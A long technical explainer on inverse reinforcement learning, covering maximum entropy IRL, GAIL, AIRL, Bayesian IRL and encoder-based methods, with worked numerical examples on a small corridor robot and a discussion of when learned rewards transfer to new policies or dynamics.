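# Learning reward functions from expert demonstrations with encoders and decoders, and when the learned reward can train a new policy

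## Rewards, demonstrations and encoders

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function, a rule that scores each action in each situation, from an expert's behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function, and an agent searches by trial and error for the behaviour with the highest total score. Many IRL methods use two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compresses situations or whole recordings of the expert into a short list of numbers, and the decoder computes a reward from that list.

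Researchers try to infer rewards from demonstrations because rewards are hard to write by hand. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car merging onto a congested freeway. A designer might add a point for each action that brings the car's speed closer to that of the traffic and deduct a point for each action that moves it further away. But a car could match speeds perfectly and still cut in too close to the car behind, so the designer has to add terms for distance and then decide how to weight the terms. Drivers make these trade-offs every day, and datasets of their merges already exist.

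### Markov decision processes

IRL research mostly describes the expert's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the dynamics (the probability of each next state, given the current state and action), a reward function $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

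Suppose a small robot is in a corridor with three positions: the hall, the doorway and the charging dock. Its two commands are forward, which moves it one position towards the dock, and back, which moves it one position away or leaves it in place if it is in the hall. The robot receives one point for reaching the dock and nothing for any other step. Once it reaches the dock, it stays there. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9.

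The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by $\gamma$ once for every step of delay. A robot that starts in the hall and goes forward twice collects 0 on the first step and 1 on the second, so its return is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The value function $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. For the policy that always goes forward, the doorway has value 1 and the hall 0.9. The action-value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. Going back from the doorway earns 0 and puts the robot in the hall, which has value 0.9, so the action-value is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

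The difference $Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$ is the advantage of the action. Here it is 0.81 − 1 = −0.19, so one wrong command lowers the expected return by 0.19. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains the three quantities with chess: the value is the score of a position under a fixed way of playing, the action-value is the score of the position together with the next move, and the advantage is how much better that move is than the player's usual play. An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state, and a finite discounted MDP always has one.

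Occupancy describes where a policy spends its time. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) defines it as the normalised discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state-action pair:

$$d^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)$$

For the robot that always goes forward from the hall, the occupancy is 0.1 in the hall, 0.09 in the doorway and 0.81 in the dock, where it then stays. Multiplying each entry by its reward, adding the results and dividing by $1-\gamma$ gives the value of the hall, 0.09 × 1 ÷ 0.1 = 0.9. Two policies with the same occupancy therefore earn the same expected return under every reward function, so a learner that matches the expert's occupancy also matches the expert's expected return, even if it doesn't know the expert's reward function.

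The inverse problem has the same setup, but without the reward, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) attributes the word "inverse" to this omission. Instead of the reward, the learner has demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states, with or without actions, from an expert doing the task. The true reward is the function that the expert pursues or the designer intends, and the learned reward is the function that the learner infers to use in its place.

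### Copying actions and inferring rewards

Behavioural cloning, the simplest way to use demonstrations, involves no reward. It treats each recorded state as an input and the expert's action as the correct answer, and fits a policy to these pairs by supervised learning. It needs no trial and error in the environment. However, a small mistake can put the agent in a state that no demonstration contains, where the next mistake is likely to be larger. Dean Pomerleau encountered this problem in 1988 with ALVINN, a neural network that learned to drive a van from a human driver's example. The human never strayed far from the path, so the network had no examples of how to get back to it.

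How fast such errors accumulate depends on the setting. The growth can be mild when the agent picks from a finite list of actions. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), the analysis in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) implies that a different training loss may be enough to stop performance getting worse as tasks get longer. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that with continuous actions, such as the torques on a robot's joints, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task even under stable dynamics. It also gives preliminary evidence that expert data covering more of the state space avoids this. Cloning may therefore work well enough while the environment stays as it was in the recordings, and the better argument for learning a reward is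 about what happens when the environment changes.

IRL takes two steps, one more than cloning. The learner first infers a reward function under which the expert's behaviour is optimal or nearly so, then runs reinforcement learning on that function to obtain a policy. Arora and Doshi describe an early success with model helicopters, in which researchers inferred an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight, then used the resulting reward to teach a real helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

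Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the approach its usual justification in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They wrote that all of reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward function, not the policy, is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". *EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses a road network to illustrate why a reward function is more succinct. In a network of 1,000 junctions with three roads out of each, a policy for reaching one destination needs an entry for every road, or 3,000 entries, and policies for every possible destination need three million. A reward function that scores each road needs 3,000 entries, and a planner can use it to find a route to any destination.

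Arora and Doshi observe that even a change in how noisy the dynamics are can make a learned policy unusable, while the reward remains as good as before. Suppose a technician wires the corridor robot's motor backwards, so that the forward command now drives it away from the dock. The cloned policy keeps pressing forward in the hall and never leaves. A learner that has the reward "one point for reaching the dock" tries both commands and soon finds that pressing back twice gets it there.

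This argument holds only if the learner has found the right reward, and behaviour alone does not single one out. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. Potential shaping, which adds the discounted change in some function of the state to the reward, also leaves the optimal policies unchanged. IRL methods therefore need a behaviour model, an assumed rule for how an expert's reward produces the expert's actions, and usually some preference among the rewards that fit.

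### Autoencoders and the evidence lower bound

The corridor robot's reward fits in a table with a few entries, but a table won't work for a robot that sees through a camera, because its state is an image of many thousands of pixels and it will hardly ever see the same image twice. It needs a compressed description in which similar situations lie close together. The standard tool for learning one is the autoencoder, a pair of networks called the encoder and the decoder. The encoder maps an input $x$ to a latent vector $z$, usually much shorter than $x$, and the decoder maps $z$ to a reconstruction of $x$. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the reconstruction error, such as the squared difference between the original and reconstructed pixels. Because $z$ is too short to hold everything, the encoder keeps the information that reduces this error most.

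Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, gave this design a probabilistic form, the variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder outputs a distribution over latent vectors, $q(z|x)$, typically a Gaussian with a mean and a variance for each coordinate. Its decoder outputs a distribution over inputs, $p(x|z)$. A third distribution, the prior $p(z)$, is the same for every input and is normally a standard Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Ideally training would maximise $\log p(x)$, the log-probability that the whole model gives to the data. That would mean averaging the decoder's output over every possible latent vector, which is infeasible with neural networks, so Kingma and Welling maximise a quantity that never exceeds it, the evidence lower bound:

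$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] \;-\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The expectation scores reconstruction by measuring how probable the original input is under the decoder's output, given a latent vector drawn from the encoder's distribution. The other term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are identical. Here it penalizes the encoder for storing information about $x$ in $z$. With a single latent coordinate, the penalty is zero if the encoder outputs mean 0 and variance 1 for every input, but then $z$ is noise and carries no information about $x$. If the mean moves to 2 for one input and the variance stays at 1, the penalty for that input rises to 2, so the change helps only if the reconstruction score improves by more than 2.

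The gap between the two sides of the inequality is the divergence between the encoder's distribution and the exact distribution of latent vectors given the input. *Autoencoders* (2020) notes that raising the bound therefore also makes the encoder more accurate. Gradients do not pass through a random draw, so Kingma and Welling compute $z = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, where the encoder supplies the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and a separate noise variable $\varepsilon$ supplies all the randomness.

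IRL methods use these parts in different ways. The input may be one state or a whole demonstration, and the decoder may output a reward, a prediction of what comes next or a policy instead of a copy of the input. The bound contains no reward, so a VAE trained on the corridor robot's camera images raises the bound more by reproducing the wallpaper, which fills most of each image, than by reproducing the small light that marks the dock.

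### Three uses of a learned reward

The least demanding use of a learned reward is to guide a policy that trains alongside it. Training alternates between updating the policy for a few steps to increase the reward and updating the reward to separate the policy's new behaviour from the expert's. The reward only has to give the current policy a useful direction for its next update, and it is no longer needed once the policy is trained. Abbeel and Ng (2004) point out in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that their algorithm returns a policy that performs close to the expert's level, as measured by the expert's own reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward.

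Retraining is a harder test, in which the learned reward is frozen and a newly initialised policy trains on it in the same environment. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the ability to do this as the advantage of IRL over plain imitation. The new policy starts out behaving almost randomly, so it passes through states that the old policy had stopped visiting long before the reward took its final form, and it may find and exploit errors in the reward there. Sapora and colleagues tried retraining with a conventional IRL method on simulated walking robots, in the same environments the demonstrations came from. The four-legged Ant finished with a negative score, and Hopper, Walker and Humanoid stopped improving at a level below the expert's.

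The most ambitious use of a learned reward is to train a policy under new dynamics, for a new body or on a new task. For example, *f-IRL* (2020) learned a reward for running forward from 16 demonstrations by a healthy simulated Ant, then used that reward to train a policy for an Ant with two disabled legs. The disabled Ant learned to crawl, using those legs as props. This gait appears in none of the demonstrations, so a policy cloned from them could not have copied it. Applying a driver's learned road preferences to a destination missing from the data would be an example of a new task.

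Success in co-training does not show that a reward will work for the other two uses. A policy that matches the expert is evidence about the whole sequence of rewards it trained on, whereas retraining uses only the last one. Successful retraining in the original environment also does not show that the reward will work in a changed one. Suppose the corridor robot instead gets "one point for pressing forward in the doorway". In the original corridor, this reward matches "one point for reaching the dock" at every step, so demonstrations recorded there cannot be used to distinguish the two, and a new policy would learn to dock equally well from either. If the motor is reversed, a robot that optimises the doorway reward shuttles between the doorway and the hall, collects a point on every pass, and never docks.

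Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put a number on this kind of failure. For a learned reward $r$, a true reward $r_E$ and dynamics $P$, they define

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(r,P) = V^{*}_{P}(r_E) - V^{\pi_P(r)}_{P}(r_E)$$

where $\pi_P(r)$ is the policy that is optimal for the learned reward under $P$. This is the best score that any policy could reach by the true reward, minus the score that the policy optimised on the learned reward does reach. Their values include a bonus for randomness in the policy. Without it, the shuttling robot loses 0.9 out of a possible 0.9. To judge a reward they take the largest loss over a whole set of dynamics.

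*Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) identifies two obstacles to reusing rewards learned by adversarial imitation, a common form of co-training. The reward depends on the dynamics in which it was learned and on the policy that trained with it. Better optimisation does not remove the dependence on dynamics. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of behaviour models, a reward learned under one set of dynamics is not guaranteed to have the right optimal policies under another, even when the two are almost the same.

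## Inferring a reward from expert behaviour

### Rewards that make a known policy optimal

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* starts with the easiest case, in which the learner knows the dynamics and the expert's whole policy. It characterises every reward function under which that policy is optimal. Its rewards, $R(s)$, depend only on the state.

A policy is optimal if no single change of action would raise the expected return in any state. The agent collects $R(s)$ whatever it does in $s$, so its actions differ only in the value of the states they lead to. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the condition for optimality from this. For every state $s$ and every alternative action $a$,

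$$\sum_{s'} P(s'|s,\pi(s))\,V^{\pi}(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,V^{\pi}(s')$$

Each value is a weighted sum of rewards, so these are linear inequalities in the unknown rewards.

Suppose the expert in the corridor always goes forward, and let $x$, $y$ and $z$ be the rewards for each step spent in the hall, the doorway and the dock. With a discount factor of 0.9, the dock is worth $10z$, because the robot stays there for good. The doorway is worth $y + 9z$ and the hall $x + 0.9y + 8.1z$. Going forward is optimal in the hall if the doorway is worth at least as much as the hall, and in the doorway if the dock is worth at least as much as the hall. After simplification,

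$$x \le 0.1y + 0.9z, \qquad x + 0.9y \le 1.9z$$

A reward of 1 for the dock and 0 elsewhere satisfies both inequalities. A reward of 1 for the doorway and 0.5 for the dock also satisfies them, because the robot can't stand still in the doorway and earns more by staying in the dock than by going back and forth. Any constant reward, including zero everywhere, satisfies them too.

Ng and Russell therefore prefer the reward with the largest gap between the action-value of the best action and that of the second-best, according to lecture slides by Martin. The Gradient describes a further penalty on the absolute size of the rewards, which favours simple reward functions. In the corridor, the total gap over the hall and the doorway is $2.52z - 1.8x - 0.72y$. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and there is no penalty, the method returns 1 for the dock and −1 for the other two positions. With a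 penalty of 2 per unit of reward, only the dock's reward widens the gap by more than the penalty, so the method returns 1 for the dock and 0 elsewhere. The expert behaves identically in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the penalty.

Their other algorithms relax the starting assumptions. One handles state spaces too large for a table by writing the reward as a weighted sum of features. Another works from recorded trajectories when the learner doesn't have the expert's policy.

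### Matching feature averages

A feature is a number that describes a state, such as 1 if the car is in the middle lane and 0 otherwise. Abbeel and Ng assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s) = w\cdot\phi(s)$, with unknown weights $w$. The expected return of a policy is then $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$, where

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\phi(s_t)\Big]$$

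lists the discounted total that the policy accumulates of each feature. If the totals of two policies lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each other, their returns differ by at most $\varepsilon$ under every weight vector of length 1 or less. The learner therefore doesn't have to match the expert's full occupancy, only these totals.

Their algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. In each round, it finds the weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin, then uses reinforcement learning to compute the optimal policy for those weights. It stops when the margin falls to $\varepsilon$ or less. Some mixture of the policies found, in which one is drawn at random at the start of each run, then matches the expert's totals to within $\varepsilon$.

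Abbeel and Ng also give a number of demonstrations that is enough to guarantee this result. For 64 features, an error of a tenth of the largest possible return, and 95% confidence, the number is about 100,000. This is a worst-case bound, and it grows slightly faster than the number of features.

*Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes each round's weights as a classifier that separates the expert from every policy found so far. The next policy is one that this classifier labels as the expert. But the classifier reflects only the remaining differences between the expert and the policies found. In the simpler of Abbeel and Ng's two versions, the weights equal the expert's feature totals minus those of the current mixture of policies, so they shrink towards zero as the match improves. The last weight vector is therefore a poor estimate of the expert's reward.

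### Maximum entropy

Matching the expert's feature totals doesn't determine a single policy either. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) notes that when the expert is imperfect, many different mixtures of policies produce the same totals. It chooses the distribution over trajectories with the highest entropy, or uncertainty, among those that match the totals. This adds no preference between trajectories beyond what the features require.

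Let $\tau$ be a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions), $f(\tau)$ the sum of the features along it, and $\tilde f$ the average of these sums over the demonstrations. Assume for now that each action has a certain outcome. The problem is to maximise $-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau)$ under the constraints that $\sum_\tau P(\tau)f(\tau) = \tilde f$ and that the probabilities add up to 1. Attach a multiplier $\theta$ to the feature constraint and a multiplier $\eta$ to the sum of the probabilities. Setting the derivative with respect to each $P(\tau)$ to zero gives

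$$-\log P(\tau) - 1 + \theta\cdot f(\tau) + \eta = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad P(\tau|\theta) = \frac{\exp(\theta\cdot f(\tau))}{Z(\theta)}$$

where $Z(\theta)$ is the sum of the numerator over all possible trajectories. The multipliers $\theta$ now play the part of reward weights. Trajectories with equal reward are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a trajectory's probability by $e$, about 2.72.

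The remaining task is to find the $\theta$ that makes the demonstrations most probable. Their average log-probability is $L(\theta) = \theta\cdot\tilde f - \log Z(\theta)$, and the derivative of $\log Z(\theta)$ is the average of $f(\tau)$ under the model. So

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_\tau P(\tau|\theta)\,f(\tau)$$

which is the expert's feature averages minus the model's. If the expert's routes contain more miles of motorway than the model's do, the next update raises the weight on motorway miles. The updates stop when the averages agree.

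The simplest example has one state and two actions. Suppose an expert picks the right-hand action 80 times in 100, and let $\Delta$ be the reward of the right-hand action minus that of the left-hand one. The model picks the right-hand action with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$, and the gradient with respect to $\Delta$ is $0.8 - p$. With equal rewards, $p = 0.5$, so the gradient is 0.3 and $\Delta$ rises. At $\Delta = 1$, $p$ is about 0.73 and the gradient has fallen to 0.07. The gradient reaches zero when $p = 0.8$, where $e^{\Delta} = 0.8/0.2 = 4$ and $\Delta = \ln 4$, about 1.39. The fit depends only on the difference between the rewards, so rewards of 0 and 1.39 fit exactly as well as rewards of 10 and 11.39.

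This answer also depends on an assumption about how consistently the expert follows the reward. A more general model divides every reward by a temperature $\alpha$ before taking the exponential, and the calculation above sets $\alpha$ to 1. At temperature 2 the same 80 choices in 100 imply a difference of 2.77, and at temperature 0.5 they imply 0.69. The choices determine only the ratio $\Delta/\alpha$, so a later learner has to use the same temperature as the estimate to behave like the expert. Trained at temperature 0.5 on the difference of 1.39, it would pick right 94% of the time instead of 80%. If the expert had picked right all 100 times, the gradient would never reach zero at any temperature and the estimated difference would grow without limit, unless the method penalises large weights.

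Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on routes driven by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks. The road network had more than 300,000 states, and 22 features described each route by the miles on each type of road and the number of each type of turn. On trips withheld from training, the model's most probable route overlapped with the driver's actual route for 78.8% of the distance on average. A planner that chose the fastest route reached 72.4%.

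An older behaviour model, in which the probability of each action depends on the value of its best continuation, came close at 77.3%. However, it can give equally good routes different probabilities, because it splits the probability at each junction in turn. If two of three equally good routes share their first road, the older model gives those two 25% each and the third 50%, whereas maximum entropy gives each route a third.

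### Allowing for chance

When actions have uncertain outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues multiply each trajectory's weight by the probability of its transitions. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) shows that this approximation can model the expert as taking reckless risks. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 1, and a risky action gives 3 or −100 with equal probability. The safe trajectory has weight $e^{1}$, about 2.7, the risky trajectory with reward 3 has weight $\tfrac12 e^{3}$, about 10, and the one with reward −100 has a weight near zero. The model therefore gives the trajectory with reward 3 a probability of 79%, although no policy can achieve it more than half the time.

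Maximum causal entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart developed in later work, corrects this by counting only the entropy of the expert's own choices, each taken with the information available at the time. Gleave and Toyer derive the resulting policy, here at temperature 1:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \log\sum_a \exp Q(s,a), \qquad \pi(a|s) = \exp\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big)$$

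These are the ordinary value equations, except that a "soft" maximum (the logarithm of a sum of exponentials) replaces the best action's value. The risky action now has an action-value of −48.5, the average of its two outcomes, so the policy almost never takes it. When every outcome is certain, the causal model matches the original.

The model gives every action a nonzero probability, so a single mistake by the expert lowers the likelihood of a reward function without ruling it out.

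The gradient keeps its form. For a reward $r_\theta$ with any parameters $\theta$, it is

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the soft-optimal policy for the current reward. Nothing here requires a weighted sum of hand-made features. If an encoder compresses the state and a decoder computes the reward from the latent vector, $\theta$ can include the parameters of both, and one gradient trains the two together. Gleave and Toyer note that a non-linear reward loses the original justification in terms of feature matching, though the method still seems to work well in practice.

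### Full solutions and alternating steps

The second expectation in the gradient takes a lot of computation because it is an average over the soft-optimal policy, which changes whenever the reward does. On the road network, Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing every route by working backwards from the final states to get the action probabilities, then forwards from the start to get the expected number of visits to each road. Both passes require a map. For a walking robot with unknown dynamics, the equivalent is a complete run of reinforcement learning after every reward update. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm also solves a full reinforcement learning problem each round.

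Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, use duality, a standard relation between pairs of optimisation problems, to explain why this takes so much computation. They prove that maximum causal entropy IRL is the dual of an occupancy-matching problem, which is to find the most random policy that visits each state-action pair as often as the expert does. The reward values are the multipliers that enforce this match. Classic IRL methods repeatedly update the multipliers a little and then solve completely for the policy. This is efficient when the policy is easy to solve for, but in IRL each update requires a full run of reinforcement learning.

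An alternative that takes less computation is to keep one policy throughout and improve it slightly after each reward update. Guided cost learning, a 2016 method by Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel, does this and corrects for the policy being out of date. It samples trajectories from the current policy and weights each one by the exponential of its reward, divided by its probability under that policy. As Gleave and Toyer explain, these weights let the method estimate the gradient without an optimal policy, so a few steps of reinforcement learning after each reward update can be enough.

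An alternating method saves a great deal of computation compared with an exact inner solver, but its final reward has not passed a retraining test, even in the original environment. With an exact solver, the final reward has in effect already passed that test, because the solver computes the policy from the current reward alone.

### GAIL

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), Ho and Ermon's method, adapts the generative adversarial network, a design for producing realistic images. One network generates images while another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. In GAIL the policy takes the place of the image generator. Given a state and an action, the discriminator $D(s,a)$ outputs the probability that the pair came from the expert and not from the current policy. (Ho and Ermon use the opposite labels, with the same result.) The two networks have opposed objectives:

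$$\min_\pi\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1-D(s,a))] - \lambda H(\pi)$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the causal entropy of the policy and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. Training repeats a short cycle:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record its state-action pairs.
2. Take one gradient step on the discriminator, which raises $D$ on the expert's pairs and lowers it on the policy's.
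3. Take one reinforcement learning step on the policy, with $-\log(1-D(s,a))$ as the reward.

The policy step limits how far the policy may move, because the gradient estimate is noisy and a large step could undo earlier progress.

If the discriminator were perfect at every stage, the policy would minimise the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its occupancy and the expert's, apart from the entropy term. The divergence is zero only when the two occupancies are identical. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) restates this result as the basis for extensions to several agents. With few demonstrations, exact matching would be a bad goal because the policy would have to avoid every state-action pair missing from them. A neural network discriminator reduces this problem by treating similar pairs alike.

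Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, where it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On Humanoid, it matched the expert with every number of demonstrations tried, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations on Reacher, a simple arm task. GAIL needed about as much interaction with the environment as reinforcement learning had needed to train the expert on the true reward.

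Some scores on tasks of this kind may overstate how much information a learned reward contains. The reward $-\log(1-D)$ is always positive, and in several of these tasks the run ends when the robot falls over. Gleave and Toyer cite a finding that the one-legged Hopper appears competent if it receives the same positive reward on every step until it falls. They recommend comparing methods in environments where every run has the same length.

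A good GAIL policy can leave behind a useless reward. For a fixed policy, the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(s,a) = \frac{d^{E}(s,a)}{d^{E}(s,a)+d^{\pi}(s,a)}$$

where $d^{E}$ is the expert's occupancy and $d^{\pi}$ the policy's. Return to the expert who picks the right-hand action 80 times in 100. Against a policy that picks each action half the time, $D^*$ is 0.8/1.3, or 0.62, for right and 0.2/0.7, or 0.29, for left. The corresponding rewards are 0.96 and 0.34, so the policy shifts to the right. Once it too picks right 80% of the time, $D^*$ is 0.5 for both actions and both earn $\ln 2$, about 0.69. A new policy trained on this frozen reward would have no reason to prefer either action. If the first policy overshoots and picks right 90% of the time, left earns more than right, although the expert's preference has not changed.

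In larger tasks, the discriminator settles at 0.5 on every state-action pair that the expert and the policy visit. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) call it unsuitable as a reward for this reason. In practice, training stops short of the exact optimum, so the discriminator's output still varies from pair to pair, but much of this variation reflects the last policy's remaining errors.

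### AIRL

Fu and colleagues keep GAIL's alternating cycle and change the discriminator. In adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), it has the form

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a|s)}$$

The discriminator's only trainable part is the function $f$. The other term, $\pi(a|s)$, is the probability that the current policy gives to the action, and the program reads it directly from the policy. After each discriminator step, the policy takes a step to increase

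$$\log D(s,a) - \log(1-D(s,a)) = f(s,a) - \log\pi(a|s)$$

The fractions inside the two logarithms have the same denominator, which cancels. Summed over a trajectory, the right-hand side is the total of $f$ plus a bonus for randomness, so training the policy to maximize this sum is maximum entropy reinforcement learning with $f$ as the reward and a temperature of 1.

*Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) points out that AIRL's policy step differs from that of an ordinary adversarial game, which would hold the whole discriminator fixed, including the old policy's probabilities inside it. In AIRL, those probabilities change along with the policy, which makes the policy step an entropy-regularised reinforcement learning problem. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also reports that AIRL minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence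 from the policy's occupancy to the expert's, whereas GAIL minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

When the policy matches the expert, AIRL's discriminator also outputs 0.5 everywhere. But an output of 0.5 now means that $\exp f(s,a)$ equals $\pi(a|s)$, and the policy's probabilities are by then the expert's, so

$$f^*(s,a) = \log\pi_E(a|s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

The last step uses the maximum causal entropy model, under which the logarithm of the expert's probability is the soft version of the advantage. In the example with two actions, $f^*$ is $\ln 0.8$, or −0.22, for right and $\ln 0.2$, or −1.61, for left. The difference is $\ln 4$, the same as maximum entropy IRL found. With a perfectly trained discriminator at each stage, the two methods assign these values:

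| Policy picks right | GAIL reward, right | GAIL reward, left | AIRL $f$, right | AIRL $f$, left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.96 | 0.34 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 80% (same as expert) | 0.69 | 0.69 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 1.10 | −0.22 | −1.61 |

The part of AIRL to keep is therefore $f$. The full training signal, $f - \log\pi$, is zero for both actions once the policy matches the expert, so freezing it would lose the same information that GAIL loses.

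In tasks with more than one step, $f^*$ is an advantage, so it already includes the later consequences of each action under the original dynamics. In the corridor, it favours the forward command even after the technician reverses the motor. Fu and colleagues therefore also propose a version that splits $f$ into a reward and a shaping term, and prove that under certain conditions this version recovers, up to a constant, a reward that depends only on the state.

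AIRL imitates experts about as well as GAIL does. With 50 demonstrations per task, Fu and colleagues' AIRL scored 1,239 on Ant and 1,840 on Half-Cheetah, compared with 1,359 and 1,643 for GAIL and 1,538 and 1,811 for the experts. An earlier design, whose discriminator classified whole trajectories, scored −671 on Half-Cheetah, worse than random actions. Fu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because a discriminator trained on only 50 complete expert trajectories can easily learn to recognise each one.

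*Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) extends AIRL with supervised guidance from the expert's data. *Integrating AIRL-Based Reward Estimation into a Control Method Using Fuzzy Inference* (2026) uses AIRL's alternating cycle to estimate rewards for a controller.

The result about $f^*$ applies at the end of a successful run, and Gleave and Toyer stress that AIRL is not guaranteed in general to get there. Until the policy matches the expert, the two also visit states at different rates, which cannot happen in the single-state example. The best $f$ is then $\log\pi_E(a|s)$ plus the logarithm of the ratio of the expert's visit rate at $s$ to the policy's. If the policy visits a state ten times as often as the expert does, $f$ is lower there by $\ln 10$, about 2.3, for every action. This penalty moves the policy back towards the expert's states, but it depends on the current policy and not on the task. If training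 stops early, some of the penalty remains in the frozen reward, which is one reason a new policy may fail to learn from that reward.

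## Models whose latent variable is the reward

Maximum entropy IRL and AIRL each return one reward function, although many others explain the demonstrations equally well. Bayesian IRL returns a probability distribution over reward functions instead. Several methods compute such a distribution with an encoder, so the latent variable is the reward.

### Bayesian IRL

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the expert's actions as evidence about an unknown reward function $R$. The learner starts with a prior $p(R)$, which describes how plausible each reward function is before any demonstration. The behaviour model then gives the probability of the demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$ under each reward function:

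$$p(\mathcal{D}|R) = \prod_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}} \frac{\exp\big(\beta Q^{*}(s,a)\big)}{\sum_b \exp\big(\beta Q^{*}(s,b)\big)}$$

Here $Q^{*}$ is the action-value under the optimal policy for $R$, and $\beta$, the rationality coefficient, is an inverse temperature. The expert acts at random when $\beta = 0$ and almost always takes the best action when $\beta$ is large. This model of the expert is called Boltzmann-rational. Multiplying $p(\mathcal{D}|R)$ by the prior and normalizing gives the posterior $p(R|\mathcal{D})$, the distribution over reward functions given the demonstrations.

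A prior also keeps the estimate finite when an expert picks the right-hand action all 100 times. With a standard Gaussian prior on the reward difference and $\beta = 1$, the most probable difference is about 3.4, compared with 0.4 after a single choice. Ramachandran and Amir prove that Ng and Russell's method is a special case. When the learner knows the expert's whole policy and that policy is optimal, the method returns the most probable reward function under a Laplace prior, which favours rewards near zero.

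Ramachandran and Amir approximate the posterior with a random walk through the space of reward functions, which visits each one in proportion to its posterior probability. Each step requires the optimal action-values for a new reward function, which are manageable to compute in a small table. But Chan and van der Schaar (2021) point out in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that training a neural network to estimate action-values can take hours, and that the walk would repeat this training thousands of times. Variational inference instead approximates the posterior by optimisation, using a distribution $q(R)$ from a convenient family, usually Gaussians. It adjusts the distribution's parameters to maximise the same evidence lower bound that trains a variational autoencoder, with the demonstrations in place of the input and the reward in place of the latent vector.

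### CWAE-IRL

Kusari (2019), in *CWAE-IRL*, kept the autoencoder and changed what it reconstructs. (The letters CWAE stand for conditional Wasserstein autoencoder.) The encoder receives a state, an action and the next state, and outputs the mean and variance of a single number $r_t$, which Kusari calls the reward. The decoder receives the state, the action and a sample of $r_t$, and predicts the next state. Up to constants, the loss is

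$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|s_{t+1} - \hat{s}(s_t,a_t,r_t)\big\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{MMD}\big(q(r),\,\mathcal{N}(0,1)\big)$$

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the distance between a sample of the encoder's outputs and a sample of Gaussian noise. Kusari used it because the Kullback–Leibler divergence became very large with small samples.

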